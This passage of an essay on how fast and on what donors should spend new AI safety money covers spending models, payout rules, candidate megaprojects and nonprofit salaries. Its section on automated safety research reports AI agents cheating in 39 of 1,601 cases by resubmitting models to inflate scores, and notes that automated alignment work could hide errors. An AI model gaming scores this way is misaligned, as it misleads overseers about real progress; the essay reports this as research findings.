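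Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is that it ignores research funded by anyone else. The funder in the model also cannot delay AGI, so the model leaves out much of what advocates of restraint want to fund. It represents new donors only as growth in the existing fund. Cook and Corlouer tried adding a steady inflow of money and doubted that it would change their advice much, but the two-period example suggests that an inflow several times the size of the fund would.

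They also assume that money buys little research in the last months before AGI. They give spending in that period an exponent of 0.05, so doubling it adds less than 4 per cent to research output. One of their reasons is that the useful work may by then happen inside a few companies under heavy security. If outside researchers could instead hire capable AI systems in those months, money kept in reserve would be worth much more than it is in the model.

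A second version of the model treats money, skills and trust as one stock that grows by 40 per cent a year at first. With that much growth, spending is most intense after the most likely year for AGI to arrive. One commenter on the forum version of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* wondered whether such a strange result was a reason to reject the model. Cook and Corlouer explain that the stock is still growing faster than the chance of a later arrival is falling. They concede that they assign very little probability to AGI arriving in the next few years, which holds down early spending.

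*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a separate model in which money left over after AGI keeps some value. In that model, AGI arriving earlier still favours faster spending, so this result does not depend on assuming that leftover money is worthless.

### Arrival dates in 2022 and now

When Cook and Corlouer wrote, the median forecast for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus was 2040, with a quarter of the probability before 2030 and a quarter after 2072. In Metaculus's July 2026 list of questions on AGI, the median for the first general AI system was October 2032. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported a median of 2050 among its experts, assuming AGI arrives this century. Its definition of AGI is demanding because AI has to outperform a professional in the top tenth of every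 mainly non-physical occupation.

The Metaculus date is about six years away, closest to the first column of the table, where AGI was eight years away and the best rates were 25 to 35 per cent. The experts' date is 24 years away, between the other two columns, where the best rates range from 5 to 18 per cent. A donor could follow either forecast and still spend faster than funders did in 2022, but one forecast implies an annual budget several times larger than the other.

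Spending too slowly appears to be a worse mistake than spending too fast. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) compares a funder who believes in short timelines with one who believes in medium ones. If AGI is coming soon, a funder who was almost certain of the later date gains 40 per cent by switching to the right schedule. A funder who makes the opposite error gains 20 per cent by switching. Someone who finds both dates equally plausible should therefore lean towards spending faster, as far as the same guessed inputs can be trusted.

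### Lock-ups, payout rates and share prices

Much of the new money is not yet available, because Anthropic's shareholders have agreed to lock-ups that bar them from selling for a time after the flotation. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35 per cent after the first quarterly results. After that, they must fix the number, price and date of each sale in advance, and many then have to wait 60 days. Most lock-ups end by mid-May 2027, but the founders' can last until November 2027 (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), and the founders' pledges are not legally binding. Existing donors therefore have until about the middle of 2027 before the largest gifts can begin.

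Even when donors are free to sell their shares, the money may take years to reach a charity. American private foundations must pay out about 5 per cent of their assets a year, and a meaningful share of them pay only that minimum, according to Fortune's *Philanthropy's best kept secret* (2026). Berger expects the rule to apply eventually to the OpenAI Foundation, which would then have to pay out about $11 billion a year on a stake of $220 billion. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* explains that Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund has no minimum because it is a company that Anthropic owns. Canelakes adds that the fund has announced no timetable for its grants.

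Donor-advised funds have no minimum payout either, and the firms that run them earn fees on whatever stays inside. Rob Reich called them a scandal for this reason. Berger replied that they pay out about 20 per cent a year on average, far more than foundations. Reich accepted an overall figure of 15 to 20 per cent but pointed out that the industry doesn't publish rates for individual accounts, some of which sit untouched for a lifetime. Bridgespan (2024) cites a national study that found a median rate of 9 per cent. At that rate, an account whose investments earn 8 per cent shrinks by less than 2 per cent a year.

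Reich claims that the rich have historically given away 1 to 1.5 per cent of everything they own each year, and *What if the third wave is a puddle* cites GiveDirectly's chief executive for a similar historical rate of 1.2 per cent. Berger's 20 per cent does not contradict Reich's claim, because it covers only money that donors have already put in a donor-advised fund. Ransohoff's 10 per cent applies to pledged and expected gifts as well as to assets that a charity already holds, so reaching it depends on donors keeping their promises and spending quickly. Berger calls 10 per cent "not crazy", but organisations would be unwise to hire in expectation of it until the new donors have given at that rate for a year or two.

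Share prices can change the total faster than any payout rule. At about $95 a share, Anthropic's fund, its employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts were worth $156 billion on the first day of trading. By the following Monday they were worth $144 billion, Canelakes calculates. That drop is more than six times what philanthropists expect to commit to AI safety in 2026. Large sales could lower the price further. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, the stage of the lock-up that ends by May frees as many as 3 billion shares for sale, about three times the number the company floated.

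In the two-period example, ordinary ups and downs in the share price don't change how much to spend first, for the same reason that the return doesn't, though they are a reason to sell some shares and buy others. The risk of losing everything is a reason to spend more first, because it acts like a lower q. A 20 per cent chance that the shares become worthless cuts q from 0.5 to 0.4 and raises the best proportion to spend in the first period from 67 to 71 per cent.

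### Signs of spending too fast or too slowly

Signs that donors are spending too fast include pay rising much more than the number of researchers, unspent grants building up at organisations that cannot hire, and several funders offering to pay for the same project. A later sign is a slump like the one at the NIH.

When donors spend too slowly, grantmakers reject applications they rate highly, experiments wait for computing time, and good researchers leave because nobody renews their grants. Assets that keep growing while payouts stay near the legal minimum are also evidence that donors are spending too slowly.

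Signs of spending too fast and too slowly can appear in the same year. A famous laboratory may hold two years of unspent cash while a capable newcomer gets nothing, in which case the problem is how donors divide the money. To judge the overall speed, a grantmaker can compare the weakest project it funded this year with the weakest it expects to fund next year. If this year's is clearly better, the grantmaker should have spent more this year.

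## Choosing projects that can use $100 million a year

A donor who wanted to spend $1 billion on AI safety in one year could make about 140,000 grants of BlueDot's average size, or fund ten megaprojects at $100 million each. The field has too few grantmakers to handle that many small grants, so spending this quickly depends on finding some very large projects. Most of the candidates are still ideas with rough cost estimates.

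| What the money buys | Rough cost | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for researchers outside AI companies | $100m a year | A guess |
| AI labour for safety research | $127m for each project that succeeds | A proposed grant in three stages |
| Better security at AI companies | No estimate | |
| Masks for every American | $3bn, once | Three masks each at $3, for 350m people |
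| Public campaigns | At most $500m a year | A guess; a large American anti-smoking campaign cost about $80m a year |
| Lobbying and elections | $300m | The AI industry's own lobbying and election money |
| A government research programme | $24bn | The cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money |

The table leaves out a plan to spend about $7 billion a year on hiring 250 people away from AI companies, because its success depends mainly on how those people respond to pay.

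### Computing, security and masks

Safety researchers inside AI companies value their employers' huge supply of computing. Those outside seldom complain of a shortage, possibly because they plan only experiments that fit the computing they have. A budget of $100 million a year would give each of the roughly 600 technical staff counted in 2025 about $167,000 of computing a year. Nvidia has already made British researchers a promise worth $50 million a year, half that budget. Large experiments also need engineers to run them and contracts with the companies that own the machines, and a small group can take months to arrange both. The money would most help teams that have already designed an experiment and know how many machines it needs.

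Donors could also pay AI companies to take precautions that cost slightly more than the companies would spend on their own, such as better physical security at data centres. Better security would make it harder for a thief to copy a model and run it without its developer's safeguards. The main concern is that the money might add nothing, because AI companies are far richer than their donors and have commercial reasons to protect their models. Precautions that seriously slowed a company down would cost it more than any donor could repay. A grant therefore makes sense only for a specific measure that a company has already costed and decided not to fund.

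AI could help somebody design a disease that kills on a catastrophic scale, and a stock of good masks would help people survive it and keep working. Buying masks requires factories and warehouses but hardly any AI researchers, so donors could spend billions on them without competing for scarce staff. The masks would do nothing against AI systems that seized control of infrastructure or weapons. If donors spent $3 billion to give everyone in the country three disposable masks, those masks would not last long in an epidemic. If 50 million people keep the country's food, water and electricity running, the same money would buy each of them about 20 masks, which might protect everyone better.

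Some other ideas could use large sums but would achieve less. The American government sells residence permits for $1 million each, so permits for 100 foreign safety researchers would cost $100 million. The permits would make the researchers' lives more secure, but most of them would do the same work without one. Rewarding AI systems for reporting misbehaviour could use almost any sum, but researchers have tried this only in a few small experiments, and it might encourage systems to make false reports.

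### Public campaigns and politics

*How to Actually Spend Billions on AI Safety*, a 2026 essay from The Counterfactual, argues that research cannot absorb billions of dollars because only a few thousand people work on AI risk. Film studios, advertisers and political campaigns can spend that much because they already know how to reach a mass audience. A blockbuster film costs $200 million to $300 million to make and market, and Barack Obama's 2012 election campaign spent $1.1 billion.

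According to the essay, Americans support AI regulation but seldom vote on it. About 73 per cent favour safety requirements. But in the Yale Youth Poll of spring 2026, AI ranked near the bottom of 30 issues, at 24 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the cost of living. Politicians therefore lose few votes by ignoring AI, and without laws, companies can ignore safety researchers' findings.

The essay's figures support spending hundreds of millions of dollars on politics, but not billions. The industry spending it lists totals $295 million: $105 million on federal lobbying by the AI industry in 2025, a $125 million election fund that the essay attributes to OpenAI, and $65 million from Meta for state elections. On the safety side, it lists $310,000 spent by the CAIS Action Fund, a lobbying group, and $20 million that Anthropic gave to Public First, an advocacy group. Donors could match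 the industry's total with less than a sixth of what philanthropists expect to commit to AI safety in 2026.

Much of the new money is already in foundations or donor-advised funds, which American law bars from funding election campaigns. Anthropic's shareholders could give as private citizens, but opponents would say that the owners of one AI company were buying rules to restrain its rivals.

Mass media could absorb more money, though there is little evidence that such spending changes policy. According to the essay, Nvidia raised its lobbying budget sevenfold in 2025, to nearly $5 million, and the government then weakened export controls on chips, but this does not show that the lobbying caused the change. *The AI Doc*, a documentary by an Oscar-winning director, sold roughly 64,000 tickets in American cinemas, while *The Social Dilemma*, a film about social media, reached 100 million households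 because Netflix promoted it. So donors should probably secure distribution before they pay for production. Coca-Cola spends about $4 billion a year on advertising, but a safety campaign of that size would probably make people suspicious of its funders.

It is also unclear what a campaign would achieve. The essay proposes a coalition of people who are angry about surveillance, pollution from data centres, chatbots that harm children, and lost jobs. That coalition could win laws on all four issues without reducing the risk of extinction. Before paying to reach a large audience, a donor should know which law the campaign is meant to get passed.

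### A grant in three stages

Research might be able to absorb billions if people didn't have to do it. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes paying for AI labour. An applicant would describe a pipeline, a repeatable process in which AI systems do most of the work. The applicant and the funder would then agree on a plot of some measure of safety against money spent on the pipeline, which the funder would use to decide whether to pay for the next stage.

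| Stage | Pipeline | Staff and overheads | Total | Condition for going further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3m | $2m | $5m | The measure of safety rises with spending |
| 2 | $10m | $4m | $14m | Further points on the plot, for example four, show little or no slowing |
| 3 | $100m | $8m | $108m | Safety is still improving; the funder might then try $1bn |

Paying in stages limits how much a funder can lose on bad ideas. Suppose ten teams each receive the first $5 million, three reach the second stage and one reaches the third. The funder spends $50 million, $42 million and $108 million on the three stages, or $200 million in all. Ten full grants would have cost $1.27 billion. The third stage could start only a few months after the second. The Apollo researcher wants funders to announce such grants publicly, because capable founders have other options and will not plan a $100 million project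 if they expect funders to refuse it.

The agreement has to specify what counts as a good plot. Suppose a pipeline finds 20 separate faults in AI models for $1 million, 40 for $10 million and 60 for $100 million. AI researchers often plot such results on a logarithmic scale, where each step along the bottom is ten times the last. The results then form a straight line and show no sign of slowing. But each additional fault costs $450,000 on average between $1 million and $10 million of spending, and $4.5 million between $10 million and $100 million. A funder can avoid being misled by setting the highest price it will pay for each additional fault.

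Critics worry most that applicants will find ways to improve the measure without improving safety. The proposal's example measure is the number of distinct, seriously misaligned "features", or internal patterns, that a pipeline finds in a model and a human expert confirms. A pipeline could raise this number by splitting one pattern into ten. One reader also questioned what such patterns prove, since even a well-behaved model needs a concept of terrible behaviour to recognise it.

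The Apollo researcher accepts that this could happen, but replies that funders should look for better measures, and that if applicants game every one, the funders will have learned to stop the programme. That is a good answer for the first stage, because $5 million is a fair price for the lesson. It is less convincing for the third stage, because a gamed plot looks like a successful one until somebody checks it another way. Before each payment, the funder could ask outsiders to run a test that the applicant has never seen. Applicants also should not choose the measure alone, because some will have a commercial interest in it. Apollo, for example, is building a product that monitors AI systems, and monitoring is one of the proposal's two most obvious uses for such a grant.

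Another reader pointed out that $100 million is a sizeable share of all the money for AI safety, so a successful pipeline ought to remove a sizeable share of the risk. The third stage alone would use about 6 per cent of what philanthropists expect to commit in 2026. One response was that funders have enough spare money to make such grants without cutting others. But they could also save that money for a better project next year.

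### AI systems as safety researchers

By August 2026 AI systems could do some safety research, though in November 2025 it was still reasonable to object that they could not. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known faults of language models to correct, including deception, flattery and unsupported claims. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to retrain a small model, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. It then shared the result with the other agents and tried again.

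Each fault had three to five public tests. The score on a test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

improvement = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

If a model behaves well in 60 per cent of cases before retraining and 80 per cent afterwards, the method has closed half of the gap to 100 per cent. Chen and colleagues combined the test scores using a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. They rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

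The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. These methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents optimised for only one test, their improvements did not carry over to other tests, so a staged grant that relied on a single measure would be risky.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic, which employs some of the researchers, reports that on deception the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the people 20 per cent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts, some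 of which were lucky. The agents did no better when they started from a human idea. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes an earlier experiment in which agents also outperformed people at training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one.

The agents cost about $4 an hour each, compared with the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid people. Five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, not counting the chips. At that price, $100 million would keep about 2,850 agents working around the clock for a year, and the field does not have enough well-defined problems for that many. It would make more sense to spend a large budget on computing. Chen and colleagues expect some harder faults to appear only when AI systems work on a task for days, so each experiment would take far longer than half an hour.

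These results apply only to faults that researchers already know how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often cannot easily check alignment research. AI systems could then produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, even if no system is trying to deceive anyone. Developers would wrongly conclude that their next model was safe. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems whose results could be tested, so their success does not answer this argument.

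They also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training. In a trial closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The corrected model scored 65 per cent in an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. This is impressive for so little time, but the early version had already received some safety training.

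The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score. Chen and colleagues excluded these cases from their results. A funder who pays for rising scores would need to repeat the measurements, because scores can rise by chance even when the model hasn't changed.

### Past programmes with large budgets

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is the usual model for spending a lot of money quickly. Its physicists already understood nuclear fission well enough to calculate that a bomb was feasible. They still had to produce enough uranium and plutonium and make them explode, which was a huge but well-defined task. Most of the money paid for factories and the materials they produced, and a test explosion in the desert showed that the plutonium design worked. By contrast, alignment researchers have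 no agreed theory of how to control a system more capable than themselves, and no single test could prove that they had succeeded.

Samuel Hammond proposed in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) that the American government should make the leading AI companies share their plans and work together on safety. The government would also build secure data centres with no internet connection, where the companies would have to train and test their most dangerous models. Outside scientists would get access to large models, and government departments would get computing power to train their own.

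Hammond pointed out that the Manhattan Project cost $24 billion, while training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, cost at most $200 million. He argued that the government could afford to build much more powerful models years before companies found them profitable, and so discover their dangers early. That was plausible in 2023, when $24 billion was at least 120 times the cost of training GPT-4. But $24 billion is now about a third of what Anthropic alone has to pay for computing and infrastructure within a year. It could still pay for a lot of testing, but it would not put the government years ahead of the companies.

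The European Human Brain Project had a similar annual budget to an AI safety megaproject, but it lacked the kind of theory that the Manhattan Project had. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram promised to simulate the brain's 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer within ten years. The European Union awarded him about €1 billion in 2013, as Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* recounts. Many neuroscientists thought that even a perfect copy of the brain's wiring would explain nothing about memory or emotion. But the European Commission wanted a showcase that would help European industry catch up. A secret jury of 25 experts, few of them neuroscientists, chose the project from six finalists.

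Christoph Ebell, later the Human Brain Project's executive director, told Scientific American that the large sum had encouraged everyone involved to promise more and then repeat one another's promises. Markram and two colleagues controlled the board that divided the money among 112 institutions, and some of it went to their own work. In 2014 more than 800 scientists signed a letter attacking the project's science and organisation, many of them angry that its leaders had cut research on cognition. The board voted in February 2015 to disband the three-person executive committee, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015). A mediation committee of 27 scientists, with two dissenters, agreed with the critics on almost every point.

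After the revolt, the project concentrated more on shared data and software. By 2023 it had received €607 million from the EU and produced more than 3,000 publications, a detailed brain atlas and a research platform with about 8,500 returning users. Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024) called the results impressive in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, an independent assessment written for the Commission department that had funded the project. But they described the project's objective as building digital infrastructure for neuroscience, which is far more modest than what Markram had promised. The money bought useful tools, though a programme that had set out to build them might have avoided two years of conflict.

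The EU gave the same sum to a programme on graphene, a known material that engineers wanted to turn into products. When Scientific American compared the two programmes in 2015, the graphene programme had not faced such a revolt. The American BRAIN Initiative met similar scepticism at first. Its organisers spent a year letting scientists define its aims in public workshops, and then many teams competed for grants. AI safety includes both kinds of work. Reducing a fault that researchers can measure is closer to the graphene programme. Finding out how to verify the goals of a system smarter than its makers is closer to brain science, so funding several competing teams is more likely to work than funding one large plan.

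A more recent example is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme run by ARIA, the British government's agency for ambitious research. The original 2024 plan was to show that powerful AI could help run systems such as power grids with mathematical guarantees of safety. ARIA hoped this would build support for using powerful AI only with such safeguards. According to ARIA, it planned to give one nonprofit £18 million to develop the machine learning, and first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals.

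The agency cancelled the award shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have chosen none of the teams, because AI companies were likely to develop many of the same capabilities soon. The £18 million went instead to open-source tools for proving that software and other systems work correctly. The agency later also dropped a planned round of grants for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, adds in *Safeguarded AI* that countries had become less likely to agree on the original safeguards in time.

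The cancelled award was nearly a third of the programme's budget, and its purpose had largely disappeared in less than two years. Because the agency had funded only proposals by then, it could still spend almost all of the money on something else. A donor who had paid the £18 million at the start would have had much less freedom to redirect it.

### When safety money speeds up AI

Safety funding can also do harm if it helps someone build dangerous AI sooner. Hammond admits that his programme might create a superintelligence by accident, but he would prefer to discover the danger in a secure laboratory.

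Critics of safety donors often cite the $30 million over three years that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, granted in 2017 to OpenAI, which was still a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, hoping to influence how it handled safety. Five years later, OpenAI released ChatGPT and set off the commercial race that many safety donors now want to slow down. The critics argue that the donors helped pay for that race and made OpenAI look like a responsible place to work.

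Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, more than thirty times the grant. They also see the grant mainly as a way to gain a say in the company's decisions. It is hard to tell what that influence achieved. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. When the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, pressure from employees and investors brought him back within days. The grant probably did little to speed up AI, but it does not seem to have secured lasting control either.

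A similar grant would matter even less to an AI company today. Another $100 million would add about 5 per cent to the philanthropic commitments expected for AI safety in 2026, but it equals only 0.14 per cent of what Anthropic has to pay for computing and infrastructure within a year. New ideas are more dangerous than grants, because every company can use them. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way to train AI systems on human judgements, partly to make them safer, and the method later helped turn language models into popular products.

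The Apollo researcher sees the same danger in teaching AI systems to do conceptual research on alignment, which might also make them better at capabilities research. The reply is that somebody will have to do this work anyway, since AI companies plan to rely on automated research, and that some of the gains would be specific to safety. Recipients should also be careful about what they publish and stop if the work helps capabilities more than safety. But the proposal requires every recipient to publish enough detail for the public to benefit, so the grant agreement would need an exception for dangerous results.

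The argument that somebody will do the work anyway also weakens the case for paying for it, because a donor adds little if AI companies would soon do the same research. Dalrymple cancelled his £18 million award for this reason. Even the tools that replaced it could make AI more powerful, which masks cannot do, because he expects AI companies to use the tools to train better models.

### Telling a ready project from an idea

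After an accident, a government could suddenly offer very large sums for AI safety. Officials in a hurry would probably choose from existing proposals, including some that had little to do with extinction. That is a good reason to write "shovel-ready" proposals in advance, naming people who could start within weeks and explaining what they would do first. Such proposals might also persuade politicians that a large project is possible.

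But the Human Brain Project had a famous leader, an existing team and a detailed plan, and it still went wrong. ARIA's experience suggests that only the first stage of an AI project deserves a detailed plan, because the rest may soon be out of date. Before making a large payment, a donor could ask:

- Which people will start next month, and have they agreed to do it?
- What exactly will the money buy? "$100 million for computing" is an idea, while a list of experiments with the number of chips each one needs is the start of a plan.
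- What has the team already achieved with a tenth of the budget?
- Does the plan depend on a discovery that nobody has made yet? If so, the donor should begin with smaller grants to competing teams.
- What result would end the project, and who outside it will check?
- Will anyone who helps to divide the money also receive some of it?
- Would an AI company or a government soon pay for the same work?
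- Could the results make AI more powerful, and what will the team keep private?
- What will happen to the staff if the next payment does not come?

Masks for essential workers come closest to qualifying, because they need no new discovery and a donor can start with a small order. AI labour is ready for a $5 million first stage, working on faults that researchers can measure, but not yet for $100 million. Automated conceptual research, a Manhattan Project for alignment and a mass campaign without a specific law to support are still only ideas.

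## Setting salaries

Most of the projects a donor might fund, apart from masks, need skilled people, and AI companies want many of the same people. A safety organisation that pays too little may lose them to those companies. If it pays more than it needs to, it can hire fewer people, and it may simply take them from another safety group that the same donors support.

### What ordinary posts pay

Lightcone Infrastructure is a nonprofit in Berkeley that runs a conference centre and LessWrong, a web forum where people have long discussed AI risk. For 2025 it budgeted $1.4 million for its six core staff, or about $233,000 each. Their salaries averaged about $190,000, and the rest covered payroll taxes and similar costs. The median salary was about $160,000. The chief technology officer, who had previously made over $400,000, earned about $300,000.

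"Senior" technical staff at OpenAI earned about $900,000 a year in cash and shares in late 2025, according to an informal estimate. Nonprofits, universities and government institutes have no shares to offer. If, for example, $300,000 of the $900,000 was cash, a researcher who moved to a nonprofit at Lightcone's average salary of $190,000 would give up $110,000 a year in cash, or $710,000 a year including shares.

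The value of AI company shares also changes quickly. After a rise like Anthropic's in 2026, employees who leave before their shares vest give up a large gain, so they are expensive to hire. But people who already own valuable shares, as many Anthropic employees do, may not mind a lower salary, and nonprofits may find some of them easier to hire once the lock-ups end and they can sell.

Short contracts also give some indication of current pay. Chen and colleagues paid the people in their experiment $150 an hour, which would come to $300,000 for a year of 2,000 hours. Contractors usually charge more per hour than employees earn, because contractors have gaps between jobs and pay for their own benefits.

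Figures like these are too scattered to show how far pay across the whole field lags behind industry. *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market*, an essay on hiring in effective altruism (EA), proposed asking employers how much less they pay than their staff could earn at companies, other nonprofits and other EA organisations.

### The case for paying near the market rate

*A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* argues that an organisation that cannot fill a post should first check whether its salary is competitive. If it is, the organisation should put more effort into finding candidates. If not, it should consider raising the salary. If it can't afford to, its problem is a shortage of money rather than talent.

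Low pay deters experienced people most, because they can usually earn more elsewhere and more of them have children and mortgages. Younger applicants may also care more about the status of working on an important problem. The essay suggests low pay worsened an imbalance in effective altruism in 2018, when organisations lacked managers and policy experts but turned away well-qualified graduates. The youth of the movement probably also explains much of that imbalance.

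*Considerations on Compensation*, by a software engineer who donates to AI safety, lists other reasons why people who already support the cause don't work for it. A typical nonprofit salary in the San Francisco Bay Area makes it difficult to raise children or buy a house near the office. People on lower pay also save less, so they have fewer options if their circumstances change. Software engineers can lose more in later earnings than they lose from the pay cut, because technology companies may give little credit for years spent at a small nonprofit. For example, an engineer who takes $100,000 less for three years loses $300,000, and she loses another $400,000 if she then earns $40,000 less than she otherwise would have for ten years.

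High pay could also attract engineers who have never heard of AI safety. They might notice an organisation because it pays as well as Google, and then find they agree with its aims.

The philosopher and psychologist Stefan Schubert argued in a series of essays that pay in effective altruism should be substantial on average. He thinks people in the movement respond to money much as others do, perhaps more than they admit, so he expects the gains in recruitment and motivation from higher pay to outweigh its cost. He also wants the movement to treat time and money as interchangeable resources.

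Higher pay can let employees work more by paying for help at home. Suppose a researcher costs her employer $200,000 a year for 2,000 hours of work, or $100 an hour. A $10,000 raise leaves her about $6,000 after tax, enough for 200 hours of cleaning or childcare at $30 an hour. If she spends half of those hours on research, her employer gets $10,000 worth of extra work and the raise pays for itself. The raise would not pay for itself if she saved the money.

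Schubert acknowledged that he had only anecdotes to support his view, and called for research. The head of a small nonprofit found it odd that very altruistic people would refuse important work unless it paid a high salary. He also suspected that higher pay at one organisation mainly draws good candidates away from others, and asked for evidence that it brings in new people. He added that he could not pay staff according to the value of their work, since a job might do £1 million of good a year and his whole budget was less than a quarter of that. Schubert replied that budgets are not fixed, and that funders should consider the value of the work when they decide how much to give. This answers the objection about budgets, but the concern that higher pay mainly moves candidates between organisations is still serious.

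Another defender of high pay argued that if early Google had paid badly on the grounds that its work was so useful, it would have lost many capable people who cared about money and saved only on those who would have come anyway. Fully altruistic employees can ask for less or donate the extra pay, though some of it goes to tax.

### Unequal pay

Schubert also thinks pay should vary between jobs. If some jobs do far more good than others, funders can encourage people to take them by offering higher pay.

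A high salary is an unreliable guide to a job's importance. The employer may be wasteful, or may have to pay more because it is so badly run that nobody wants to work there. Established organisations can also pay more than new ones whose work is equally valuable. One jobseeker said he preferred a worse-paid job, where he might make more difference, because he assumed somebody else would fill a very well-paid one. But a salary may be high because few people can do the job. If funders treat high pay as a sign of importance, grant applicants may ask for more than they need so that their work does not look trivial.

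Unequal pay can also harm a team. Wu (2022), in *Organizational Performance Pay and Compensation Dispersion*, studied professional video-game players who each received a set share of their team's rewards. When an outside change altered how teams divided rewards, teams with unequal shares performed worse than teams with equal ones. Players with large shares had more reason to contribute, but comparisons with them demoralised players with small shares. The effect may be weaker in a laboratory, where salaries are not shares of a prize. The finding is also compatible with Schubert's view, which mainly concerns differences between jobs. A funder could pay more for one kind of work while paying colleagues who do the same work similar amounts.

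### The case for paying less

Suppose a researcher would work on AI safety for $200,000 a year, and two groups with the same donor each think her work is worth $600,000. If they compete to hire her, they could bid her salary up to $600,000, and the donor could end up paying $400,000 a year more for the same research. Bidding helps only if it moves her to the group where she is more useful.

Paying high salaries also favours groups that already have money. A new organisation with only three researchers may lose one to them just when a good employee would most affect its future.

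Many people also accept less pay to do meaningful work or to work with people who share their values, so an employer may not need to pay even the market rate. An effective altruism centre in New York once advertised for an office manager at $85,000 to $100,000, when a jobs website listed typical pay for that work in the city as about $55,000. Defenders replied that Google paid its office managers $85,000 and that the centre's manager would have to set up a new office. Whether $85,000 was too much depends on whether good candidates would otherwise have worked at Google or in an ordinary office.

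Employers could stop bidding against one another by agreeing on a common pay formula, but a lawyer who has worked on competition law and AI safety warned that this would very probably be illegal in the United States, whatever its effect on salaries. The lawyer thought a funder would take less legal risk by capping salaries at the organisations it supports. Such a cap could still prevent a group from hiring an expensive engineer it needs.

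High pay may also put off the public. *Considerations on Compensation* gives the hypothetical headline "Local non-profit pays its engineers half a million dollars a year!" but argues that $300,000 probably wouldn't make a much better impression. If that's right, a group that already pays $300,000 gains little goodwill by refusing to pay more. High pay could still deter some new donors and employees, though that matters less to people who expect AGI soon.

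Some donors see lower pay as a sign of honesty, because staff who could clearly earn more elsewhere have less reason to exaggerate what their charity achieves. One such donor gave this only about 2 per cent of the weight in deciding where to give. Low pay might also select for committed applicants, though commenters on *The dangers of high salaries within EA organisations* disputed this.

### Paying a fixed share of industry pay

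Employers can base salaries on what employees need, what they could earn elsewhere, what a replacement would cost, or how valuable their work is. One participant in the effective altruism debate guessed that these methods would produce salaries from $40,000 to $400,000.

In 2021 *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure* announced that Lightcone would pay people 30 per cent less than they could earn in industry. Lightcone expected salaries to start at $150,000, and said it was open to paying $315,000 to someone who could earn $450,000 at a company. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, thinks nobody should have to give up more than 30 per cent of their pay to work there. He estimates industry pay from people's previous salaries, job offers they have received or the judgement of outsiders with industry experience.

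The rule is easy to explain, and it limits the financial sacrifice without removing it. As one reader pointed out to Habryka, it can even mean a raise for people from other nonprofits. Somebody who could earn $200,000 in industry but works for a nonprofit that pays 40 per cent less would go from $120,000 to $140,000 by moving to Lightcone.

The main drawback of setting salaries as a share of industry pay is that two people can earn different amounts for the same work. A former software engineer might receive twice as much as a former philosopher who is equally good at the job, because companies would pay the engineer more. The salary also depends on whether industry pay means total compensation or only cash. If $300,000 of OpenAI's $900,000 is cash, 70 per cent of the total is $630,000, but 70 per cent of the cash is $210,000.

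Habryka also has to estimate what long-serving employees could now earn elsewhere. Some people worried that asking staff to obtain rival offers would prompt them to leave, but he thought it would be fine if they did. Paying a fixed share of industry pay requires donors to give more whenever industry pay rises. By late 2025 Lightcone had not raised salaries for quite a while, and they were slipping below 70 per cent of industry pay. When the organisation was short of money, Habryka gave up his salary and donated about $300,000 to keep it going.

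*A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* suggests setting salaries between what other nonprofits and companies pay. If a candidate could earn $75,000 at another nonprofit and $150,000 at a company, it recommends offering about $100,000, a third of the way between the two. Lightcone's rule would give $105,000. The two methods differ more when nonprofits pay very little. If the other nonprofit paid $40,000, the first method would give about $77,000, while Lightcone's rule would still give $105,000.

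### What an additional researcher costs

Suppose, for illustration, that a group employs 100 researchers at $200,000 each, and could employ 120 if it paid $300,000. If everyone gets the higher salary, the pay bill rises from $20 million to $36 million, so the 20 additional researchers cost $800,000 each. Of that, $300,000 is the new researcher's salary and $500,000 pays for raises for existing researchers.

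cost of each additional researcher = new salary + (raise × existing staff ÷ additional staff)

The result depends heavily on the supply elasticity. The table shows what happens if the group raises everybody's pay from $200,000 to $300,000.

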